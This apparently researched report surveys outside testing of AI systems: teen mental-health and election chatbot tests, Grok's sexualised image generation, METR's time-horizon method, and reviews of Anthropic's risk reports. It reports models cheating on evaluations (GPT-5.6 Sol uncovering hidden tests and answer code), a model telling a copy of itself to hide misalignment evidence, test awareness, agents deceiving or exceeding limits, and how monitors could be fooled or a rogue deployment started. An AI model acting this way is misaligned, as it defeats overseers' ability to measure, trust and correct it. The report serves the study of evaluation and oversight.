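Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, launched its Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026 with money from foundations and AI companies. Hajdari reported in *Margrethe Vestager backs new AI Safety Institute for children* that the institute describes its approach as "modelled on independent crash-test ratings" for cars. The institute had not yet explained how it would apply this approach to products that change all the time.

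Its first study, Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), tested five therapy apps. Researchers worked with psychiatrists at Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab and held more than 3,100 exchanges with the apps, covering 13 conditions. They rated Wysa, one of the most popular apps that teenagers can download, an "unacceptable" risk. Wysa failed to recognise psychiatric emergencies, responded to obsessive-compulsive disorder in ways that can make it worse, and had no human oversight.

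Two apps that schools provide, Alongside and Sonar, did much better. In simulated crises, both had a trained person phone the test account's guardian within 15 minutes. The remaining two, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores during the testing, so the institute gave them no rating. More than 3 million users lost the apps' support without warning.

Common Sense Media's findings about missed distress and late alerts predate the institute. In November 2025, Common Sense Media and the Brainstorm Lab tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teen accounts where the companies offered them. The chatbots had got better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm. But all four missed clear signs of distress during a conversation, which the researchers called "breadcrumbs", and often looked for a physical cause instead.

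Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) reported that chatbots often gave appropriate, scripted answers to clear prompts in short exchanges. In longer conversations, which are closer to how teenagers use them, the safeguards weakened and the chatbots became distracted. A tester who asked only one question per conversation would have formed a much better impression of the chatbots.

In a separate assessment of ChatGPT, Common Sense Media tested the notifications that OpenAI can send to parents when a teenager writes about suicide or self-harm. The notifications frequently arrived more than 24 hours later, a delay that readers could not have learned about from OpenAI's announcements. OpenAI told Education Week (2025) that the November assessment did not reflect all of its safeguards, including its "industry-leading parental notifications for acute distress".

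### What users asked Grok to do

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit with core funding from three foundations, investigated Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X can prompt Grok by mentioning it in a post, and its replies are public, so AI Forensics did not have to write its own prompts. On 2 January 2026 it collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images that Grok had generated since Christmas Day. It published the findings on 5 January.

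For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) used one of Google's Gemini models to record whether each image showed a person, how old the person looked and whether they were in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. Just over half of the images showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of the images, or roughly 400, showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire. Some of Grok's images showed children under five.

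Bouchaud also checked 100 images by hand, and the results matched the model's figures for minimal attire. By the formula above, 100 images are enough to confirm a share of about half to within 10 points, which is good enough for the main finding. The figure for young people is less reliable because it depends on a model's guess at someone's age from a picture, and a random check of 100 images would include only about two cases.

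The study's great advantage is that it measured what people actually asked for. At least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok were requests for images, and nearly all the replies that summoned it came from someone other than the original poster. AI Forensics could not see images people made privately in Grok's app or on its website, and Bouchaud did not claim the sample was complete.

### What outsiders cannot see

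Testers can measure how often a chatbot fails on their questions, but because conversations with most chatbots are private, only the company knows how often people ask such questions.

NPR tested five chatbots by posing as three New York voters with different politics. All five at first declined to recommend candidates. When the testers tried again and added that the user was "in a hurry," all except Gemini produced lists of candidates. OpenAI objected that the experiment "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. The objection is fair if the aim is to estimate how many voters receive such lists, but a single list is enough to show that a chatbot does not reliably follow a rule against recommending candidates.

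Anthropic told NPR that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of Claude's American conversations during a week in September. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) later reported that conversations about elections or voting made up more than 5% of American conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day. The two figures cover different requests at different times, so both may well be correct. No outsider could have calculated either figure, and the company decides which figures to release and when.

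Answers also vary from one user to another. In NPR's test, the four chatbots gave lists to the liberal and the conservative voter but none to the independent. CyberScoop reported that States United tried to allow for this by testing Google AI in private browsing mode and from accounts with a history of visiting sites sceptical of elections. A few invented users cannot represent everyone, and each additional one adds another set of answers to collect.

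Products can change during a test. OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT would show voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works starting in autumn. IFPG was collecting answers from July to November, so its early and late ChatGPT results may come from different versions of the product.

Repeating the same questions lets researchers track how models' answers change. During the 2024 presidential campaign, MIT researchers put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost every day and gathered more than 16 million answers, according to Fortune (2025). *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) traces how the answers shifted over the campaign. Metaxa and Engler argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026) that such monitoring should be continuous, so that the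 public and policymakers can understand how AI affects politics.

Companies can make large-scale testing difficult. Their terms of service may forbid collecting answers automatically, and testers who ignore them risk losing their accounts. AlgorithmWatch could automate its questions to the Copilot chatbot, but technical restrictions at Google and OpenAI limited it to their APIs.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers who are studying risks to society request data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Vetted researchers can also apply, through a national regulator, for data that the company keeps private. Lawmakers designed these rules for social networks and search engines, and Hajdari says AI chatbots fall into a "regulatory grey zone". The case for access is stronger when the chatbot is part of a service that the law already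 covers, as Grok is on X.

AlgorithmWatch's experience shows how useful such data could be. At its request, Microsoft supplied basic usage figures for Copilot, which showed that in the four days around each vote, people made a few thousand queries that were probably about the elections. AlgorithmWatch could not tell whether they were deciding how to vote or looking up the results. A tester would normally ask a follow-up question, but AlgorithmWatch had mostly "one shot" at requesting the right data.

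### What companies changed afterwards

The fastest documented change came at xAI. By 13 and 14 January 2026, about nine days after AI Forensics published its first report, the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to below 10%. The report may not have been the only cause, since Grok had already acknowledged the abuse publicly. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) warned, however, that Grok's website and app could still produce far more explicit pictures than Grok on X, including full nudity. Months later, WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still on the platform, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. xAI removed the links WIRED had uncovered.

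AlgorithmWatch has better evidence that its work caused a change, because it planned a second round of testing from the start. It reported its findings on the elections of 1 September 2024 to the companies, then used the Brandenburg election three weeks later to see whether the answers had changed. Copilot blocked about 35% of election questions in August and about 80% by the end of the study. AlgorithmWatch saw no such response from Google or OpenAI.

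Other companies have taken longer to fix errors or left them in place. When Proof News repeated its 2024 test more than a month later, four of the five models still failed to mention that Nevada allows voters to register on election day. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information* also found small improvements, such as more complete answers from Claude and Meta's Llama 2 about voter identification in North Carolina. Meta objected that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that the public would not use it to ask about elections.

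Companies often announce a change without giving enough detail for others to tell when it happened or verify it. After the 2026 voting tests, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, and Anthropic said it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on requests for voting advice. After a joint investigation in which eight of ten chatbots helped users posing as teenagers plan violent attacks, Google said Gemini had since received stricter filters, SOFX reported.

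Even a confirmed fix may cover only part of a problem. In 2024, Microsoft's safeguards stopped Copilot from answering many questions about German elections, but they were much weaker for questions about individual candidates. Blocking questions also does not make the remaining answers more accurate. Two years later, IFPG found that a quarter of Copilot's answers about voting in the United States were wrong or out of date. The questions, country and language were different, so this does not show that Microsoft undid its earlier work.

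## Measuring what the most advanced models can do

Evaluators use controlled tests to study what a model could do with a computer, a set of tools and a difficult job, because a chatbot's answers to voters and teenagers reveal little about this. They give the model a task with a clear scoring rule, let it work without help and record whether it succeeds. Their main concern is AI research itself, because a model that could do a frontier company's research unaided might produce successors faster than people could check them.

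The best-known measure from such tests is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so the horizon measures difficulty rather than how long an AI can work unattended, though the two are often confused. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

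METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts as the task's length, which limits the effect of one very slow person. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a task that METR put at about eight hours: rewriting software for trade executions to use custom code for graphics chips, without losing any of its functions.

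The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the probability of success p on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H/t)))

H is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals H, the logarithm is zero and p is one half. The number b sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. METR fits the curve to the model's successes and failures.

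METR published 50% and 80% horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives them as 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and 27 minutes. We can calculate b from these two figures. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, and log₂ of 10.7 is 3.42. With p at 0.8, e^(−3.42b) must equal 0.25, so b is about 0.405.

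The curve then gives Opus 4.5 a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 33% chance on a 16-hour task. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by only 1.5. Because this slope is so gentle, reliability is high only on very short tasks. By the same formula, the 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

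GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it had a 50% chance of success, was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but that chance varied by task. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

### The trend and its revisions

GPT-2, from 2019, could complete tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, while GPT-5, from 2025, could complete tasks that take two or three hours. METR introduced this measure in a March 2025 paper and found that the length of tasks models could complete had doubled about every seven months.

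In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its set of 170 tasks with a set of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The long-run doubling time barely changed, from 195.8 days on the old tasks to 196.5 on the new ones, or about six and a half months. Progress since 2023 has been faster, with a doubling time of 165 days on the old tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, puts the doubling time at four months.

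Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, while doubling every four months multiplies it by eight. Starting from Opus 4.5's figure, the horizon would reach about 16 hours after one year at the slower rate and about 39 hours at the faster one.

Outside analysts have checked how much the results depend on METR's methods. METR treats its estimates of how long people need for each task as exact, although some are based on very few attempts. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human timings could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.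 The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias the analysis could not rule out.

METR's curve also assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 models. In this analysis, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls in the range where difficulty barely rises, so a small change in the model's success rate can change the estimate greatly.

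### When the hard tasks run out

To find where a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails. In early 2026 it acknowledged that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models fail. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it, because its scores then no longer show which of those models is better.

The uncertainty grows well before that point. Suppose METR had only its 31 longest tasks and a model passed half of them. By the margin-of-error formula for chatbot tests, the true success rate could be about 18 percentage points higher or lower. If the model's success rate fell as gradually with task length as Opus 4.5's, an error of that size would raise or lower its estimated time horizon by a factor of about 3.5. Running each task six times helps little if the model tends to pass or fail the same task every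 time. This is only a rough guide because METR estimates the horizon from all its tasks, but its published ranges are similarly wide. The top of the range for Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise.

Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a time horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR did not take that number literally, because there are few very long tasks and the times humans need for them are more often guesses. Cotra had expected the best horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that it considered any figure above 16 hours unreliable.

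By June, METR (2026) could no longer find an upper limit with its tasks. It ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick ceiling on the model's abilities, but the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR thought the model probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be more confident.

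### Testing GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before release

The Mythos 5 test was a predeployment evaluation, in which outsiders test a model before its public release. This usually requires the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, with no company involvement.

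In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final GPT-5.6 Sol model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safety restrictions. METR could read the model's unedited chain of thought. It also received a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR started its usual time-horizon test but could not get a robust number, because the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to uncover the tests that METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

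| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The upper end of the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it most needed.

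METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the company under assessment supplied much of the evidence. METR also judged that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed the model below even the less severe "High" level, which METR's summary did not address.

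METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published summary. METR said the review changed none of its conclusions. But it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

The evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September was narrower. METR (2026) had API access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. One was a low-budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another tested how well the model reasons about conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR did not check whether the model crossed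 any threshold in Anthropic's policies or whether it was well aligned.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers" and reports that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. Anthropic added that external testing was consistent with this. METR had drafted its own summary for the card, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Six weeks later, after seeing far more internal information, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

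METR's own tests have become a smaller part of these evaluations. METR (2026) also took about ten business days to assess Claude Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic (scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire and an interview with an employee), with its own tests as a supplement. When METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, it relied on the Speedrun result and again on information from Anthropic.

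### What can distort a result

Cheating makes scores hard to interpret. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives credit for work the model never did. METR looks for suspicious runs using keyword searches, AI reviewers and manual checks, and several people then decide how to score them. This catches known tricks, but a subtle one could go unnoticed and raise the score. METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. Models have cheated outside METR's tests too. R&D World reported that OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card.

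A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and then behave better than it would in normal use or hide some of its abilities. OpenAI let METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, and METR saw the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. Such access is the evaluators' main remedy, but it works only as long as models write out their reasoning. METR therefore welcomed OpenAI's practice of not training models against their chain of thought. Such training could teach models to conceal their intentions.

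METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring could catch cheating and attempts to conceal it, the monitoring would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. That inference is fragile, because the incidents OpenAI had shared included the model telling another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR acknowledged that a later model with a cleaner record might have learned to avoid detection, and that no ordinary predeployment test could rule this out. The evaluator Apollo Research also lists models' awareness of being tested among the limits of late-stage testing. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) proposes putting outside staff inside the companies, with the same access as employees.

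Evaluators can also underestimate a model by failing to draw out its full ability. A model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its work step by step, and a poor scaffold causes failures unrelated to the model's ability. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on its own and 91.9 in a mode that shares the work among several agents. METR tries scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fixes avoidable failures before running the main test. Afterwards it checks whether the model had enough tokens, the units of text that limit how long it can work.

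The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but software breaks and tasks need repair, so an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Ten business days of access therefore leaves little room for a second attempt. Broken software and tasks are also especially dangerous errors because they make a model look less capable than it is. METR does not manage to test every important release, and its time horizons page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

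### Tasks without an answer key

METR's standard tasks are tidier than most jobs because they come with complete instructions and a computer can score them. A researcher, by contrast, has to decide which problem is worth working on and may wait months to find out if the choice was good. In earlier work, METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks and performed substantially worse under a broader assessment than an automatic pass or fail.

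METR now tests some of this judgement too. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On tasks with checkable answers, however, some abilities continued to grow exponentially.

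Critics think results on the tidy tasks badly overstate what models can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections of the time horizon with figures OpenAI and Google had released on how their own staff use AI. One projection for September 2026 gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal figures at about 12 and 9 minutes.

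The comparison is less damaging to METR than the title suggests. The 26.7 hours is an outside estimate based on a general index of benchmark scores, and it falls in a range where METR does not trust its own measurements. The internal figures also depend on what employees ask for, and some requests may be impossible for anyone. But a gap of more than a hundredfold is too large to attribute to noise, and it is a good reason not to read a time horizon as the length of job a company could hand over to a model. METR gives a similar warning, and compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer without an experienced employee's knowledge of the project could do in two hours.

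### Whether the science is keeping up

Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but evaluation methods are still unsettled. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR that "questions abound about the state of the science" and about the field's independence. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing. More access for evaluators will not necessarily fix this. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that evaluators' new access leads to useful work.

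METR concedes much of the criticism. It says in the full title of its November update that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tasks but thought a fuller understanding would need much more work.

Adding longer tasks takes a lot of skilled work. If METR times a task by having three people each spend 40 hours on it, one data point takes 120 hours of work. A 200-hour task would take 600 hours, and a model might pass it soon after METR finished the timing. Estimating the times takes less work, but it brings back the guesswork that already weakens the longest tasks.

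METR's other response is to rely less on test scores. For Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, it also asked how Anthropic was using the models and whether they were speeding up the company's research. These questions remain useful even when a model passes every task, but answering them requires information from inside the company.

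## Reviewing companies' own risk reports

The danger a model poses inside a company depends on its abilities, which systems staff let it use, and how closely they watch it. In a risk report, a company sets out these facts and argues that the danger is acceptable. An outside reviewer then judges whether the facts support the argument.

The company first gives the reviewer an unredacted version of the report. The reviewer reads it along with any other internal material the company supplies, asks questions and sometimes interviews staff. The reviewer then writes up where it agrees and disagrees, and the company checks the text for confidential information before the reviewer publishes it. METR has published five such reviews of Anthropic's reports since October 2025.

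### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic wrote its first sabotage risk report as practice for duties it might later take on under its own safety framework. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) asked whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as hiding flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. They argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

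METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft of the risk report on 20 August 2025. The team also received a critique by Anthropic's own staff and sample data from Anthropic's tests. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to keep bad intentions out of its chain of thought. Anthropic replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

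METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account broadly matched the checklist.

The correction about training was relevant to METR's main disagreement with the report, because a model that has learned not to write down bad intentions may still act on them. METR thought Opus 4 could be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss, and that it might recognise a test without writing that it had. METR still agreed that the risk was low, because Opus 4's abilities were limited and earlier models had caused little trouble.

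Anthropic's redactions were small, and it marked each one in the public text. They covered technical details such as how it filtered training data and how its models differed between generations. METR judged that publishing these details would help competitors and add little to public understanding. But it asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor, and Anthropic added some detail. The evidence included estimates of the computing power behind each model, which METR could not verify directly.

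Anthropic released the report and METR's review together on 28 October, ten weeks after the review began. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. The published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed many of the original problems. The fixes improved the report, but readers never saw how weak the original had been. For two of Anthropic's reports in 2026, METR reviewed both the original and the revised text, and told readers to rely on its review of the original.

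### Four reviews in 2026

| METR's review | Anthropic document | Time between them | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February | 29 days | Five passages of the report |
| 8 May | February risk report, section on automated research | 10 to 14 weeks | None that Anthropic asked METR to assess |
| 20 October | August risk report, section on misalignment | 67 days | None in the review |
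| 5 November | August risk report, section on automated research | 83 days | METR describes those that affected its conclusions |

In March, METR (2026) again disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how much its alignment tests could detect. Opus 4.6 might have behaved well because it recognised the tests, and METR noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed and suspected there was more. In the full review, METR (2026) lists its own evidence, including a time-horizon estimate and early results from unreleased tests. METR accepted that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that no reviewer can have before a release.

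The review in May was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence did not establish it. The evidence included a survey of Anthropic staff about how they used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

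METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it.

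Anthropic did not ask METR to assess any redactions this time. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including the staff survey and internal tests. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A report with few redactions can therefore still omit much of the evidence readers would need to check it.

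Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages and covered February to July. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They used only the unredacted report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its feedback.

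### The Frontier Risk Report

On 19 May 2026, METR published its Frontier Risk Report, an assessment that did not start from a company's argument. The report covered February and March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how staff used them. METR also wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's posts, collected in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control over the public report.

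METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

METR tested the agents on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's own infrastructure and working out how to mimic sunlight. It also considered how the companies used agents in their own work. When progress was easy to check, as in finding security flaws or optimising code, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse when they needed strategic judgement, stealth or a sense of how an opponent would respond, all of which a lasting rogue deployment would probably require.

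METR looked for evidence of motive in incidents from system cards, private company reports and its own tests. It rated how deceptive each agent had been and how far the agent had knowingly exceeded the user's instructions. It also considered what the companies' training rewarded, and gave little weight to misbehaviour that researchers had staged. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

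METR then considered whether the companies would notice a plot. The most advanced models still needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so software that reads the reasoning had a good chance of catching one. METR tested whether models needed written reasoning by measuring how well they did on four benchmarks without it. It also relied on information about the models' design and on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. The companies' monitoring had caught many real instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and an agent could disable or fool it. Outside staff have tested the internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI and found new vulnerabilities at both.

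METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The evidence about motive is the weakest part of the argument. An agent that cheats to finish a task has shown that it will break rules, but a sustained rogue deployment would require it to keep pursuing a goal after the task was over. METR allows for this by claiming only a plausible motive for a minimal deployment. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article in an advocacy newsletter, also notes that METR did not claim that current agents could "take over", and that no federal framework requires companies to submit to such an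 assessment.

### Why METR prefers periodic assessments

Companies often use a model internally before they release it, and they never release some models. A test at release comes too late to prevent harm from that earlier use. It also doesn't cover what happens when staff later give the model new tools or permissions. In January 2025, METR argued that predeployment testing was an inadequate basis for managing AI risk. After the Frontier Risk Report, it said that periodic assessments of a whole company looked much more promising for risks from misalignment. Its broad access had let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

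Periodic assessments also free the reviewer from the tight release schedule, but they too go out of date. METR published the Frontier Risk Report seven weeks after the period it covered ended, and the companies could have started using more capable models by then. METR's next large assessment, from August to October, covered only Anthropic.

### Progress at twice the earlier rate

This time METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed benchmark scores, headcount, and data on computing power and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the benchmarks included scores for models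 Anthropic had not released. METR did not ask to use those models, but it learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could track progress that outsiders would have missed by watching releases.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

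The estimate depends heavily on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said the lower figure might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case its progress has sped up less than it seems, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, though it thought factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over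 the next year.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the acceleration will continue to compound, but METR had evidence of only about a year of faster progress. Most of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that it may not apply to messier work.

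### What the August report left out

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The unredacted version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

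The difference matters because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold applies when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI's own contribution to research, not just from more computing power. Nobody could say with confidence that Anthropic was still below the threshold, because 1.97 is so close to it and the estimates are so uncertain.

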